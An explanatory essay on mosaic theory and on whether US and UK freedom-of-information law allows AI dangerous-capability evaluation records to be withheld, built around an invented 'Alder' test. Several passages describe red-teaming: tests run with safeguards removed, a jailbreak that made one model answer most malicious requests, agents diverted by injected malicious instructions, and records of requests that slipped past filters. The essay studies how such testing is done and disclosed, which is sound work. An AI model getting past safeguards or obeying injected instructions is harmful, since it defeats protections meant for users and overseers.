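# Mosaic Theory and the Public Release of AI Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

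## What dangerous-capability evaluations record, and how records become public

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these evaluations on their own models, and independent researchers and government bodies also run them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It lists nine abilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running).

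Every test produces an evaluation record containing everything from the headline finding to the questions and the model's answers. Some parts of the record help outsiders judge whether a company or government is handling a risk well, while others might help an attacker. Once a government agency holds the record, members of the public can request it, and the agency needs a legal ground to refuse. Agencies in other fields have used mosaic theory as a ground, arguing that they may withhold items that are harmless alone because an adversary could combine them into something harmful.

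There are three main positions on how an agency should handle evaluation records. Supporters of categorical withholding would keep back every record of a given type, such as results on biological weapons, without judging each one. Supporters of publication would release results by default and cut only the passages that would directly help an attacker. Supporters of recipient review would have officials decide, case by case, who may see a record and on what conditions.

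### How testers make an evaluation

Testers begin with a threat, meaning a way a model could contribute to serious harm. They cannot safely test the harm itself, so they write proxy tasks, which are safer but require the same skills. They then try to get the model to do those tasks, and if it succeeds, the developer is supposed to act, for instance by delaying release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out this sequence and the assumption behind each step. A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if any model that could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. The test also misses any other route to the same harm. Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to publish such assumptions for outside scrutiny, except where publication would alert malicious actors to a new kind of threat.

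Testers use prompts, tools and extra training to get a model to do its best, a process called elicitation. The public version of a model will often refuse a dangerous request. A refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards (its refusals, filters and monitoring) but doesn't show what the model could do without them. Testers therefore often work on a version with the safeguards off. US government testers also examine unreleased models with protections reduced or removed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*.

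How testers elicit a model's abilities can greatly change its score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, on a test called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Readers need to know how testers got a score, because it shows only the least a model can do, and a low one may just mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

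In the last step, testers compare the score with a reference point, such as a threshold the developer set in advance or human experts' scores on the same tasks. Some run an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the model to measure uplift, the difference the model makes to their performance.

### An example record

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. A US government centre tests an AI model called Alder before its release. The threat is that Alder could help an unskilled person through laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen. The centre writes 150 questions in which an experiment has gone wrong and the model must work out why. It gives the same questions to twelve specialists. The developer has agreed to add safeguards before release if Alder beats the specialists' average score.

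| Part of the record | In the Alder record | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | Alder troubleshoots better than the specialists | Whether the model crossed the threshold |
| Aggregate scores | 63% correct overall, with a figure for each topic | How strong the model is, and in which areas |
| Comparison with experts and other models | Specialists averaged 41%, an older model 35% | How much the model adds to help that people could already get |
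| Description of method | How the centre chose the threat, wrote the questions and marked the answers | Whether the finding deserves belief |
| Elicitation settings | Refusals removed, a search tool, ten attempts per question, the exact prompts | How hard the testers tried, and how to repeat the result |
| Test questions | All 150, with the marking key | Exactly what the test measured, and which problems the testers thought mattered |
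| Transcripts | Alder's full answers, right and wrong | What the model's help looks like in practice |
| Safeguard weaknesses found | Three kinds of request that got past the filters on the release version | Where the protection fails and, until someone repairs it, how to get past it |

All eight parts belong to the results of one evaluation. Government agencies also hold two other kinds of record that are easy to confuse with results: the government's rules for which models to review and how, and the names of the organisations that get a model before everyone else. An argument for keeping Alder's transcripts secret may not apply to a list of early customers.

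### Who holds the records

The developer usually has the most complete records because its staff test the model throughout training and have the most access to it. Outside evaluators also keep their own records. Shevlane and colleagues described two kinds: researchers to whom a developer grants access, and independent auditors who judge whether a model is safe to release.

Governments began this work later. The main American tester is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and took the name CAISSI in 2026. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety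 Research*. The centre also tests models from developers that have made no commitments to it. NIST reports that in April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work.

State agencies are a fourth kind of holder. California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act all require large developers to disclose safety information, some of it to state officials, and each state has a public-records law with its own exemptions. These disclosure requirements may not survive in their present form. SpaceXAI is challenging another California law, on training data, under the First Amendment, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes how a broad ruling for the company could undo all three safety laws.

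A developer's own file is not a public record. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers the records of federal executive agencies, including the Executive Office of the President. It does not cover company records, except those a contractor manages for an agency. If the developer sends the Alder file to CAISI, CAISI's copy may become an agency record, while the original stays private. If a government tester reads transcripts on the company's own system and takes no copy, the agency may have nothing to release.

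### The Freedom of Information Act

The Act, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, requires an agency to give its records to "any person" who reasonably describes them, unless an exemption applies. The agency has 20 working days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the requester can go straight to federal court. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the records in private, and the agency must justify withholding them.

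There are nine exemptions, and none covers dangerous information as such. The nearest is a clause on records that could endanger someone's life, and it applies only to records that the government compiled for law enforcement. An agency that thinks Alder's transcripts are too dangerous to release has to find another ground, and four exemptions matter most:

- Exemption 1 covers classified information. The record must meet the criteria for secrecy in an executive order, in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, and an official must in fact have classified it properly.
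- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must either leave the agency no choice or set particular criteria for withholding.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else and that is privileged or confidential.
- Exemption 5 covers internal government memos and letters that a court would not make the agency hand over to an opponent in litigation. Drafts and advice given before a decision are the usual examples.

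These exemptions cover some parts of the Alder record better than others. Details of the model's design that the developer supplied in confidence appear to fall under Exemption 4. The 63% score is less clearly covered, because government staff produced it by running their own test. Exemption 5 would cover a memo advising on whether Alder should go on sale, but it protects the final finding much less.

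Exemption 3 applies only where another statute already protects the information. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the laws that courts have accepted. One lets the director of NIST withhold information received in an investigation if its release might jeopardise public safety, but it covers only investigations of building failures. Another protects confidential business information from cooperative research agreements between companies and federal laboratories. CAISI has signed an agreement of that type with OpenMined, a non-profit, but NIST called the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. Whether this second statute protects what those two companies hand over may depend on the legal form of their agreements.

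In 2016 Congress added a foreseeable-harm test to FOIA. Even when an exemption applies, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* explains that the agency must identify the particular harm that would follow from releasing the particular material. The test does not apply to Exemption 3, so an agency with a suitable statute need only show that the statute covers the record. Such a statute is therefore useful to anyone who wants to withhold a whole category of records.

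The agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, a duty known as segregability. The U.S. Department of Justice reminded agencies in 1993 that they must examine individual portions of a record. For Alder, the centre could not refuse the whole file merely because the transcripts were exempt. It would have to consider releasing the headline finding and the scores with the rest blacked out. Mosaic theory bears on this duty because it holds that the separated pieces may not be as harmless as they look.

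A requester cannot easily dispute the handling of a document that only the agency has seen. Courts deal with this through the Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The agency uses the index to describe each withheld record and name the exemption it relies on. A useful index for Alder would have at least eight lines. Requesters often ask for more. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, also asked in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) what proportion of each mixed document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it.

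### A request in practice

That request, sent to four agencies on 7 August 2026, concerned the White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved, but not for any test results. Two of the agencies had not acknowledged the request by 1 September, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by the lawyer who sent it. Protect Democracy then sued.

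The government responded on 30 October by withholding all 30 records, a total of 60 pages, in full. It said it could not separate any part for release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which gives the contents of the Vaughn index. The government withheld the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, and a seven-page draft executive order, which it cited as the record on legal authority, under Exemption 5. The other 28 records were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model early. It withheld these under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, on the grounds that the names came from confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny found no court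 ruling on these exemption claims as of early November.

The claim that the framework is classified seems inconsistent with what officials told reporters in August. El-Mallawany stated that the White House had reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified, and TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a spokesperson as saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Legally, the government can withhold unclassified records only if some other exemption applies. An official may have classified the text later, or the August remark may have been imprecise, and a judge can ask the government which is true.

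In October 2026 a federal judge in Washington ruled on a request for the "data cards" that describe AI models at the US tax authority, the IRS. The agency had argued that releasing much of their content would expose law-enforcement techniques. The judge granted the agency's motion in part and denied it in part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*. Neither case concerned a dangerous-capability evaluation, so neither settles how a court would treat the Alder record.

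### The requester-blind rule

FOIA officials generally may not consider who is asking, or why. In the leading case, *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists sought the FBI's criminal-history file on a private citizen, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that a requester's identity has "no bearing on the merits" of a request, except where the requester is the person whom a privilege protects. The journalists therefore had the same rights as a neighbour or a prospective employer.

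Fifteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in *National Archives v. Favish*, a dispute over death-scene photographs of Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer. The Court reasoned that an agency cannot refuse a request because of who made it, so a ruling for the requester would let violent criminals obtain pictures of their own victims. It also confirmed that requesters normally need not explain why they want a record, but must show a public interest when release would invade personal privacy under the law-enforcement exemption. The decision of 30 March 2004 was unanimous, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rules for "Survivor Privacy" in Favish* (2004).

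FOIA treats some requesters differently. Journalists and scholars pay lower fees, and people whose main work is informing the public can ask for faster handling. Intelligence agencies may not release records under FOIA to foreign governments. None of these rules gives a biosecurity researcher special access to Alder's test questions from a civilian agency such as CAISI. If the researcher is entitled to them, so is everyone else, and the agency must post a released record online once people have requested it three times. An official handling the request therefore has to consider the most dangerous person who might read the record. This makes recipient review impossible under FOIA, so its supporters have to look for other ways to share records.

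### The United Kingdom

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives a similar right to request information from public authorities, including the government department to which UK AISI belongs, and here too the applicant's identity and motives generally don't matter. The main difference is that the exemptions for national security and commercial interests are "qualified", which means that the authority must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. Information that comes from or relates to the intelligence services is exempt without this test. A British official deciding whether to release the Alder record would therefore often have to consider what good its release might do, while an American official applying Exemption 1 or 4 would not.

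## Mosaic theory and how courts have tested it

Mosaic theory can count against releasing even a single page of the Alder file, such as the one with the model's score on each laboratory topic. The scores don't explain how to grow a pathogen, but a group that already had a leaked copy of the test questions could use them to see which stages of a project to trust Alder with. The centre might refuse to release the page on that ground.

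The theory is hard to dispute as a description of how information works. Just Security calls it a fundamental principle of intelligence gathering. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, agrees that it is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but points out that people usually use it to argue for doing something. When a government uses it to argue for secrecy, a court has to decide how much the government must prove.

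### How the argument entered American law

The usual starting point is the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972), which concerned prepublication review rather than public records. Marchetti had worked for the CIA for 14 years and signed an agreement not to reveal classified information. After he resigned, he published a novel about an intelligence agency, then offered publishers an article and a book outline about his own experiences. The government asked a court to make him submit his writing to the CIA before publication. The appeals court agreed, but only for classified information that was not already public, and it gave the CIA 30 days to answer each submission.

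In the mosaic passage of that ruling, the court explained why judges should not review the CIA's classification decisions. It reasoned that the importance of one item may depend on many others, so "what may seem trivial to the uninformed" may matter a great deal to someone with a broad view. Judges could therefore decide only whether officials had classified the information and whether someone had already made it public. Judge Craven agreed with the result but objected to this limit. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable and let the challenger try to prove otherwise.

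The next important case began in 1975, when 27 people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their international messages by the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had put about 1,200 Americans on its watchlists. The plaintiffs wanted the NSA to disclose whether it had acquired their messages. The government refused, using the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The plaintiffs argued that a simple yes or no would reveal nothing about the NSA's methods.

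In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit called that argument naive and explained what an adversary could infer. A foreign government that had exchanged messages with several of the plaintiffs would know which circuits had carried them. If it then learned whose messages the NSA had and had not acquired, it could work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. The court wrote that intelligence work "in this age of computer technology" resembles the construction of a mosaic. The judges read the government's secret affidavits before agreeing with the government.

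Judge Bazelon wanted the full court to rehear the case. Senate hearings had already described one of the two interception programmes at length, and the NSA had admitted in another lawsuit that it held six of a man's messages. The trial judge, who had heard the agency's secret testimony, had not believed that confirming the interception of telegrams would do any harm. Bazelon also thought it odd that, under the ruling, judges would examine a secrecy claim more closely for a FOIA requester with no special need for the information than for plaintiffs who needed it to enforce their constitutional rights.

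The argument reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a FOIA case. A lawyer and a doctor had asked for records of MKULTRA, a CIA project of the 1950s and 1960s on drugs and other means of controlling human behaviour. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers had taken part. The CIA released all the grant proposals and contracts but withheld the names of every researcher and of 21 institutions. It relied on Exemption 3 and a statute that made its director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods".

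The Court ruled for the CIA. It read "sources" to include anyone who gives the agency information it needs for its work, even if the information is public. The Court's example was a subscription to an obscure technical journal from Eastern Europe. Anyone can read the journal, but a foreign government that learned of the subscription would know what interested the CIA. The names of institutions could likewise lead someone to the researchers. The Court thought the director deserved great deference because he knew "the whole picture" and judges did not.

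The U.S. Department of Justice noted after the ruling that the CIA had declassified this information years before. The CIA could therefore no longer rely on classification, and it won because a separate statute protected its sources. An American centre that tests AI models has no statute that broad to rely on.

### When officials can classify a compilation

For classified records, the mosaic argument is written into an executive order. Exemption 1 depends on that order, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* identifies as the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. A NASA regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*,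 repeats both conditions and defines a compilation as an aggregate of existing unclassified items.

These conditions require more of an official than the passage in *Marchetti* does, because the official must be able to identify the relationship that the compilation reveals. The separate items stay unclassified, so the clause protects only the compilation. In the Alder case, the centre might be able to classify a table that matched laboratory topics to weaknesses in the filters, if the match could damage national security, but it could not use the clause to classify a list of the topics alone.

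Some classification specialists think that even this goes too far. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, starts from the cost of secrecy and concludes that officials should classify only information they can actually keep from an adversary. A related passage on the Federation's site argues that if unclassified items reveal a secret when someone assembles them, officials should have classified the revealing items earlier, ideally when they first wrote the programme's rules. An agency that followed this advice would have to identify those items.

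### The names of the September 11 detainees

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department detained more than a thousand people. Public-interest groups used FOIA to ask for the detainees' names, their lawyers' names, the dates and places of their arrest and detention, and the reasons for their detention. The groups cited press reports that the government was mistreating detainees and obstructing their access to lawyers. The government released some information and withheld most of the rest, relying mainly on Exemption 7(A), which covers law-enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings.

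The trial judge ordered the government to release the names. She held that mosaic arguments belonged under Exemption 1 and that Exemption 7(A) required the government to assess each disclosure individually. The D.C. Circuit reversed her decision by two votes to one in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003). The majority reasoned that al Qaeda would generally know where its members had been in September 2001, and could compare that knowledge with a complete list of detainees to see where investigators were looking and which members they had missed. The groups had asked for every name, and the majority counted that against them. It also accepted a separate argument that terrorists might intimidate witnesses whose names were released, so the ruling did not depend on mosaic theory alone.

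The majority saw no reason to defer to the government on national security under some exemptions and not others. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, one of the groups that had requested the records, judges had previously applied the law-enforcement exemption to unclassified records without citing deference to the agency's expertise. The ruling thus allowed a mosaic argument to succeed for unclassified records that no secrecy statute protected.

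Judge Tatel dissented. He accepted that the government could probably withhold some of the information, but thought it had not justified withholding all of it. One of its two sworn statements came from a different dispute and concerned the harm of airing evidence at deportation hearings. In the other, the government conceded that some detainees had turned out to know nothing useful. Tatel asked what terrorists could learn from the names of people they had never heard of. He also pointed out that the government had questioned many people without detaining them, so the list might mislead an adversary. If the government had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, for example, the list would wrongly suggest that the investigation was centered in Detroit.

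The release dates mattered most to the question of abuse because, together with the arrest dates, they would show how long the government had held people. The sworn statements included no reason for withholding the release dates. The government had also announced several detainees' names, and its lawyers suggested that it might have had strategic reasons for doing so. Tatel replied that an official should explain those reasons under oath, in private if necessary. He would have let the government withhold whole categories of information if it linked each category to a likely harm.

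### Pozen's critique and the case for deference

David Pozen, then a student at Yale Law School, published the best-known critique of the theory in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He thought the theory was basically valid but objected to how agencies and courts used it. In an interview with WNYC Studios that year, he said that the reasoning has no natural limit, because almost any fact can become more dangerous when combined with others. The theory is also nearly impossible to rebut, because a requester cannot show that an unknown adversary will not use a record in an unknown way. He argued that both problems make the theory attractive to agencies that know they have a weak case.

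Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings and an appeals court approved without looking at the risks in any particular hearing. The court said it could not see the mosaic, which Pozen found strange because a court has no obvious reason to be worse at this than anyone else. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had ruled that the First Amendment did not allow the government to close all such hearings.

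When Pozen gave the interview, the government had lost only one FOIA case in which it made a mosaic argument, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of searches that it does not immediately tell the targets about. The government said that criminals could study the pattern and adapt. The court did its own analysis, found the argument too weak and ordered the release. Pozen acknowledged that the government wins most national security cases generally, so its record on mosaic claims does not prove that judges are especially generous to them.

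The judges who favour deference reply that an agency has more of the relevant information than a court can. In the detainee case the majority added that Exemption 7(A) requires a prediction, which counterterrorism officials are better placed than judges to make. An agency may also be unable to explain a dangerous inference without revealing it. In *Halkin* the court refused to let even the plaintiffs' lawyers see the secret evidence, because a protective order cannot undo an accidental leak.

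Pozen answered that judges can defer to an expert and still reject an unrealistic threat. That seems right, and the cases show how a realistic threat differs from an unrealistic one. In *Halkin* the court could say who the adversary was, what it already knew and what it would learn, but nobody did that for the detainees' release dates. Deference is also harder to justify when the agency's expertise is in a different subject. CAISI's staff would know a lot about what Alder can do, but a testing centre in the Commerce Department has less claim than the CIA to know what a hostile group already knows.

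### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Three recent rulings concern the same kind of inference, although their published summaries do not mention mosaic theory. In the first, a privacy group sought records about intelligence agencies' purchases of Americans' personal data. The Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises the decision of 2 September. The judge let the Defense Intelligence Agency withhold passages on how it analyses commercial data, because it had explained that releasing them could expose its sources and help adversaries resist collection. He did not let the Office of the Director of National Intelligence withhold two paragraphs and an 11-page email chain on the same grounds, because it had supplied only general statements about intelligence methods.

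FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) covers the other two rulings. In April 2026 a judge let the Commerce Department withhold proposals to put foreign companies on its export-restriction list. The department had argued that the proposals would reveal what US intelligence was targeting and where export enforcement was concentrated, much as the detainee list might have revealed the focus of an investigation. The judge also again took the view that an agency need not separate out the harmless parts of a record that Exemption 3 covers. If other judges agree, that view will matter in the AI framework dispute, because the government cited Exemption 3 for 29 of the 30 records.

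In March 2026 another judge ruled on the *Washington Post*'s request for crash data from cars with driver-assistance systems. Tesla drivers can see individual data points about their own cars on a phone or touch screen, so the newspaper argued that Tesla could not call this information confidential. The judge disagreed because Tesla had given it to the government in aggregate. This is close to a mosaic argument under Exemption 4, though the concern is commercial competitors rather than foreign intelligence services. The judge still rejected the redaction of information that other manufacturers had reported. Across the three cases, agencies did better when they could describe a specific harm.

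### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for withholding a record on mosaic grounds needs four things to be true:

1. The adversary does not already have this piece.
2. The adversary can get the other pieces.
3. Joining the pieces reveals something that none of them reveals alone.
4. The resulting harm is greater than the value of releasing the piece.

Agencies have often struggled to show that a piece of information is still secret. In both *Halkin* and the detainee case, the government had itself publicised part of what it wanted to protect. Its best reply is that official confirmation is valuable in itself. In *Marchetti* the Fourth Circuit distinguished rumour from disclosure by someone in a position to know, and in 2003 the D.C. Circuit thought that a complete list of detainees could confirm what terrorists only suspected about their own members. This reply works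 for facts about the government's activities but is weaker for technical facts, which an adversary can often check without the government's help.

The adversary's access to the other pieces gets less attention than it should. Tatel's Detroit example shows why this access matters: a picture with large gaps may be useless or misleading. Requiring such access can also weaken the case for secrecy, because an adversary resourceful enough to collect all the other pieces may well be able to find this one too. An agency therefore has to explain what makes this piece different.

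Critics make two arguments against the claim that combining the pieces adds something. Pozen observed that people always draw inferences from combinations of facts, so every secrecy case is in some sense a mosaic case and the label should give an agency no extra advantage. The Federation of American Scientists passage concludes that at least one of the pieces must have been sensitive all along. That is too strong for cases like *Halkin*, where the danger came from a pattern across many answers and no single answer revealed it. The compilation clause handles such cases better because it requires officials to identify the new relationship that the compilation reveals.

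American courts may never weigh the harm of release against its value. Exemption 1 contains no public-interest test, and under the foreseeable-harm test courts consider only the damage. Bazelon criticised his colleagues for ignoring the value of finding out whether the NSA had broken the law, and Tatel made the same complaint in the detainee case. An agency can therefore lawfully withhold a record even if releasing it would do more good than harm.

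### How much harm one piece adds

A small model makes these disputes easier to follow. Let L be the loss if the adversary succeeds, p₀ the adversary's chance of success without the record, and p₁ the chance with it. Then:

Expected harm of release = L × (p₁ − p₀)

The harm from releasing a record depends on how much the record helps an adversary. Even a horrifying loss does not by itself justify secrecy, because the adversary might be just as likely to cause it without the record.

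Suppose an adversary is trying to cause a $10 billion loss and has every piece of a set of information except one record, which it cannot get unless the record is released. If its chance of success is 1% without the record and 6% with it, the expected harm of release is 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million.

Now suppose that the adversary could recreate the same record nine times in ten. Its chance of success without the release would average 5.5%, because it would be 6% in nine cases out of ten and 1% in the tenth. Release would raise this to 6%, an increase of 0.5 percentage points, which for a $10 billion harm adds $50 million in expected harm. If publication were worth $100 million to the public, perhaps because it led a developer to repair its safeguards, the centre should withhold the record in the first case and release it in the second, even though its contents are the same.

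All these numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows p₀ or p₁ with much precision. An official who applies the formula to one record at a time can also underestimate the harm of releasing them all. If an adversary needs ten records and has none, releasing the first does almost no harm, and neither does releasing the next several. Only the tenth looks dangerous, and by then the other nine are public. Supporters of mosaic theory are right that an agency must sometimes assess a series of releases together, but the agency still has to say what the series would reveal.

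### Two tests of assembly from open sources

Two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons give some evidence about what people can assemble from public information. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment from 1964 to 1967. It hired three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. When they wanted to run a physical test, they described it and the laboratory's staff calculated the result for them.

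The physicists chose an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core, over a simpler type, and finished the design after about three person-years of work. The laboratory later released a heavily redacted summary, which indicates that its weapons experts found the design credible. In the model's terms, the chance of producing a design without secret documents was already high by the mid-1960s, at least for trained physicists with time and support. The experiment did not test whether they could have obtained plutonium or built the device, and a real adversary would have had to run its own tests.

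*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) began when Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, wrote a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had relied on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that some of the information was not public and that even the public parts became dangerous once Morland combined them. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction. He feared that the article could help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide.

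That September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the government could suppress such a compilation. The injunction had delayed the information's release by about six months. The value of that delay depends on Warren's point about speed, which the simple model leaves out. Withholding a record slows down even an adversary who will eventually recreate it.

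Both episodes suggest that capable people can piece together more than officials expect, but neither shows that doing so is easy. The physicists needed years, and Morland spent months on his research. For most of the history of mosaic theory, the amount of work required helped protect sensitive information.

### AI as a tool for combining records

Language models reduce the labour of combining released records, which involves finding them, reading them, noticing that two documents concern the same thing, and working out what follows. A model can do each step across thousands of pages, including the scanned releases that agencies post online. People with no training are therefore gaining access to the "broad view" that the court in *Marchetti* attributed to trained intelligence officers.

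Experiments have measured parts of this ability. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer facts such as a writer's location, income and sex from ordinary Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) trained a model on separate statements of the distance between an unnamed city and known ones. The model worked out that the city was Paris, although no single statement revealed this. The method was unreliable with smaller models and more complex patterns. Neither study used government records, and today's models are much more capable than the ones tested.

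Easier assembly makes the premise that an adversary can get the other pieces and see what they add up to more plausible, but it makes the premise that the adversary cannot get or reconstruct this one less plausible. The model shows both effects. Suppose that a secret requires ten records, that the adversary has the same independent chance of finding or reconstructing each one, and that completing the set still leads to $500 million in expected harm.

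| Chance of getting each record | Chance of getting all ten without a release | Expected harm of releasing one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| 90% | 35% | $19 million |
| 99% | 90% | $4.6 million |

As searching improves from 50% to 90%, withholding a single record becomes far more valuable, because the adversary is likely to have the other nine. Above 90%, the value falls, because the adversary will probably get the tenth as well. The overall danger is greatest in the last row, but withholding one record does little to reduce it.

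This favours secrecy mainly for records that nobody can reconstruct from published material. Alder's transcripts, for example, come from a version of the model with its refusals removed, which outsiders do not have. The case for secrecy is weaker for scores from a model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, because a competent group can run a similar test itself.

AI also partly addresses Pozen's complaint that nobody can refute a mosaic claim. An agency could run a small version of the Nth Country Experiment by giving a model the public records, with and without the disputed one, and seeing whether the extra record helps it reach the sensitive conclusion. A judge could examine the result in private. If the model never reached the conclusion, that would be weak evidence that release is safe, because a better model or a more determined team might succeed. But if the model reached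 it without the disputed record, the agency would struggle to argue that withholding the record protected anything.

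## How US government test results stopped being published

Before June 2026, anyone could read some of CAISI's test results on NIST's website without making a FOIA request. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are programs that let a model act on a computer. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

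NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, based on a November 2025 test, found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable from China at its release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind the best American ones, while DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI used some tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on PortBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, their estimated scores were 32% and 71%.

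The DeepSeek V4 report included a headline finding, scores, comparisons, an account of the method and some of the elicitation settings, which is much of what the Alder table lists. The centre kept PortBench's questions private. Its results contradicted the developer's, which showed why an outside test is worth publishing.

CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), but NIST's pages from before June 2026 show only about five reports on particular models. Three cover Chinese models, and two cover pre-release tests that CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran jointly with UK AISI. One report can cover several tests, but CAISI evidently never published most of its results. It chose the Chinese models deliberately, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish evaluations of them.

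### The executive order and the reported pause

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had called off a signing event on 21 May because he disliked the earlier text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, describes three of the order's provisions:

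- Section 3(a) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process, which would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- Section 3(b) gave them the same 60 days to agree a voluntary framework with developers. The government would get a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and selected "trusted partners" would then get early access. The order did not call this framework classified.
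- Section 2(d) called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the repair of software flaws.

The order gave the main role to the National Security Agency, whose director controls which models get the "covered frontier model" label. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes that the order also cannot be read as making licensing mandatory. The classified benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, while the Alder evaluation tests biology, so section 3(a) would not by itself make the Alder results classified.

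On 9 June, a week after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. Asked about the story, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

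Such an instruction stops an agency from publishing on its own initiative, but it does not exempt finished reports from FOIA.

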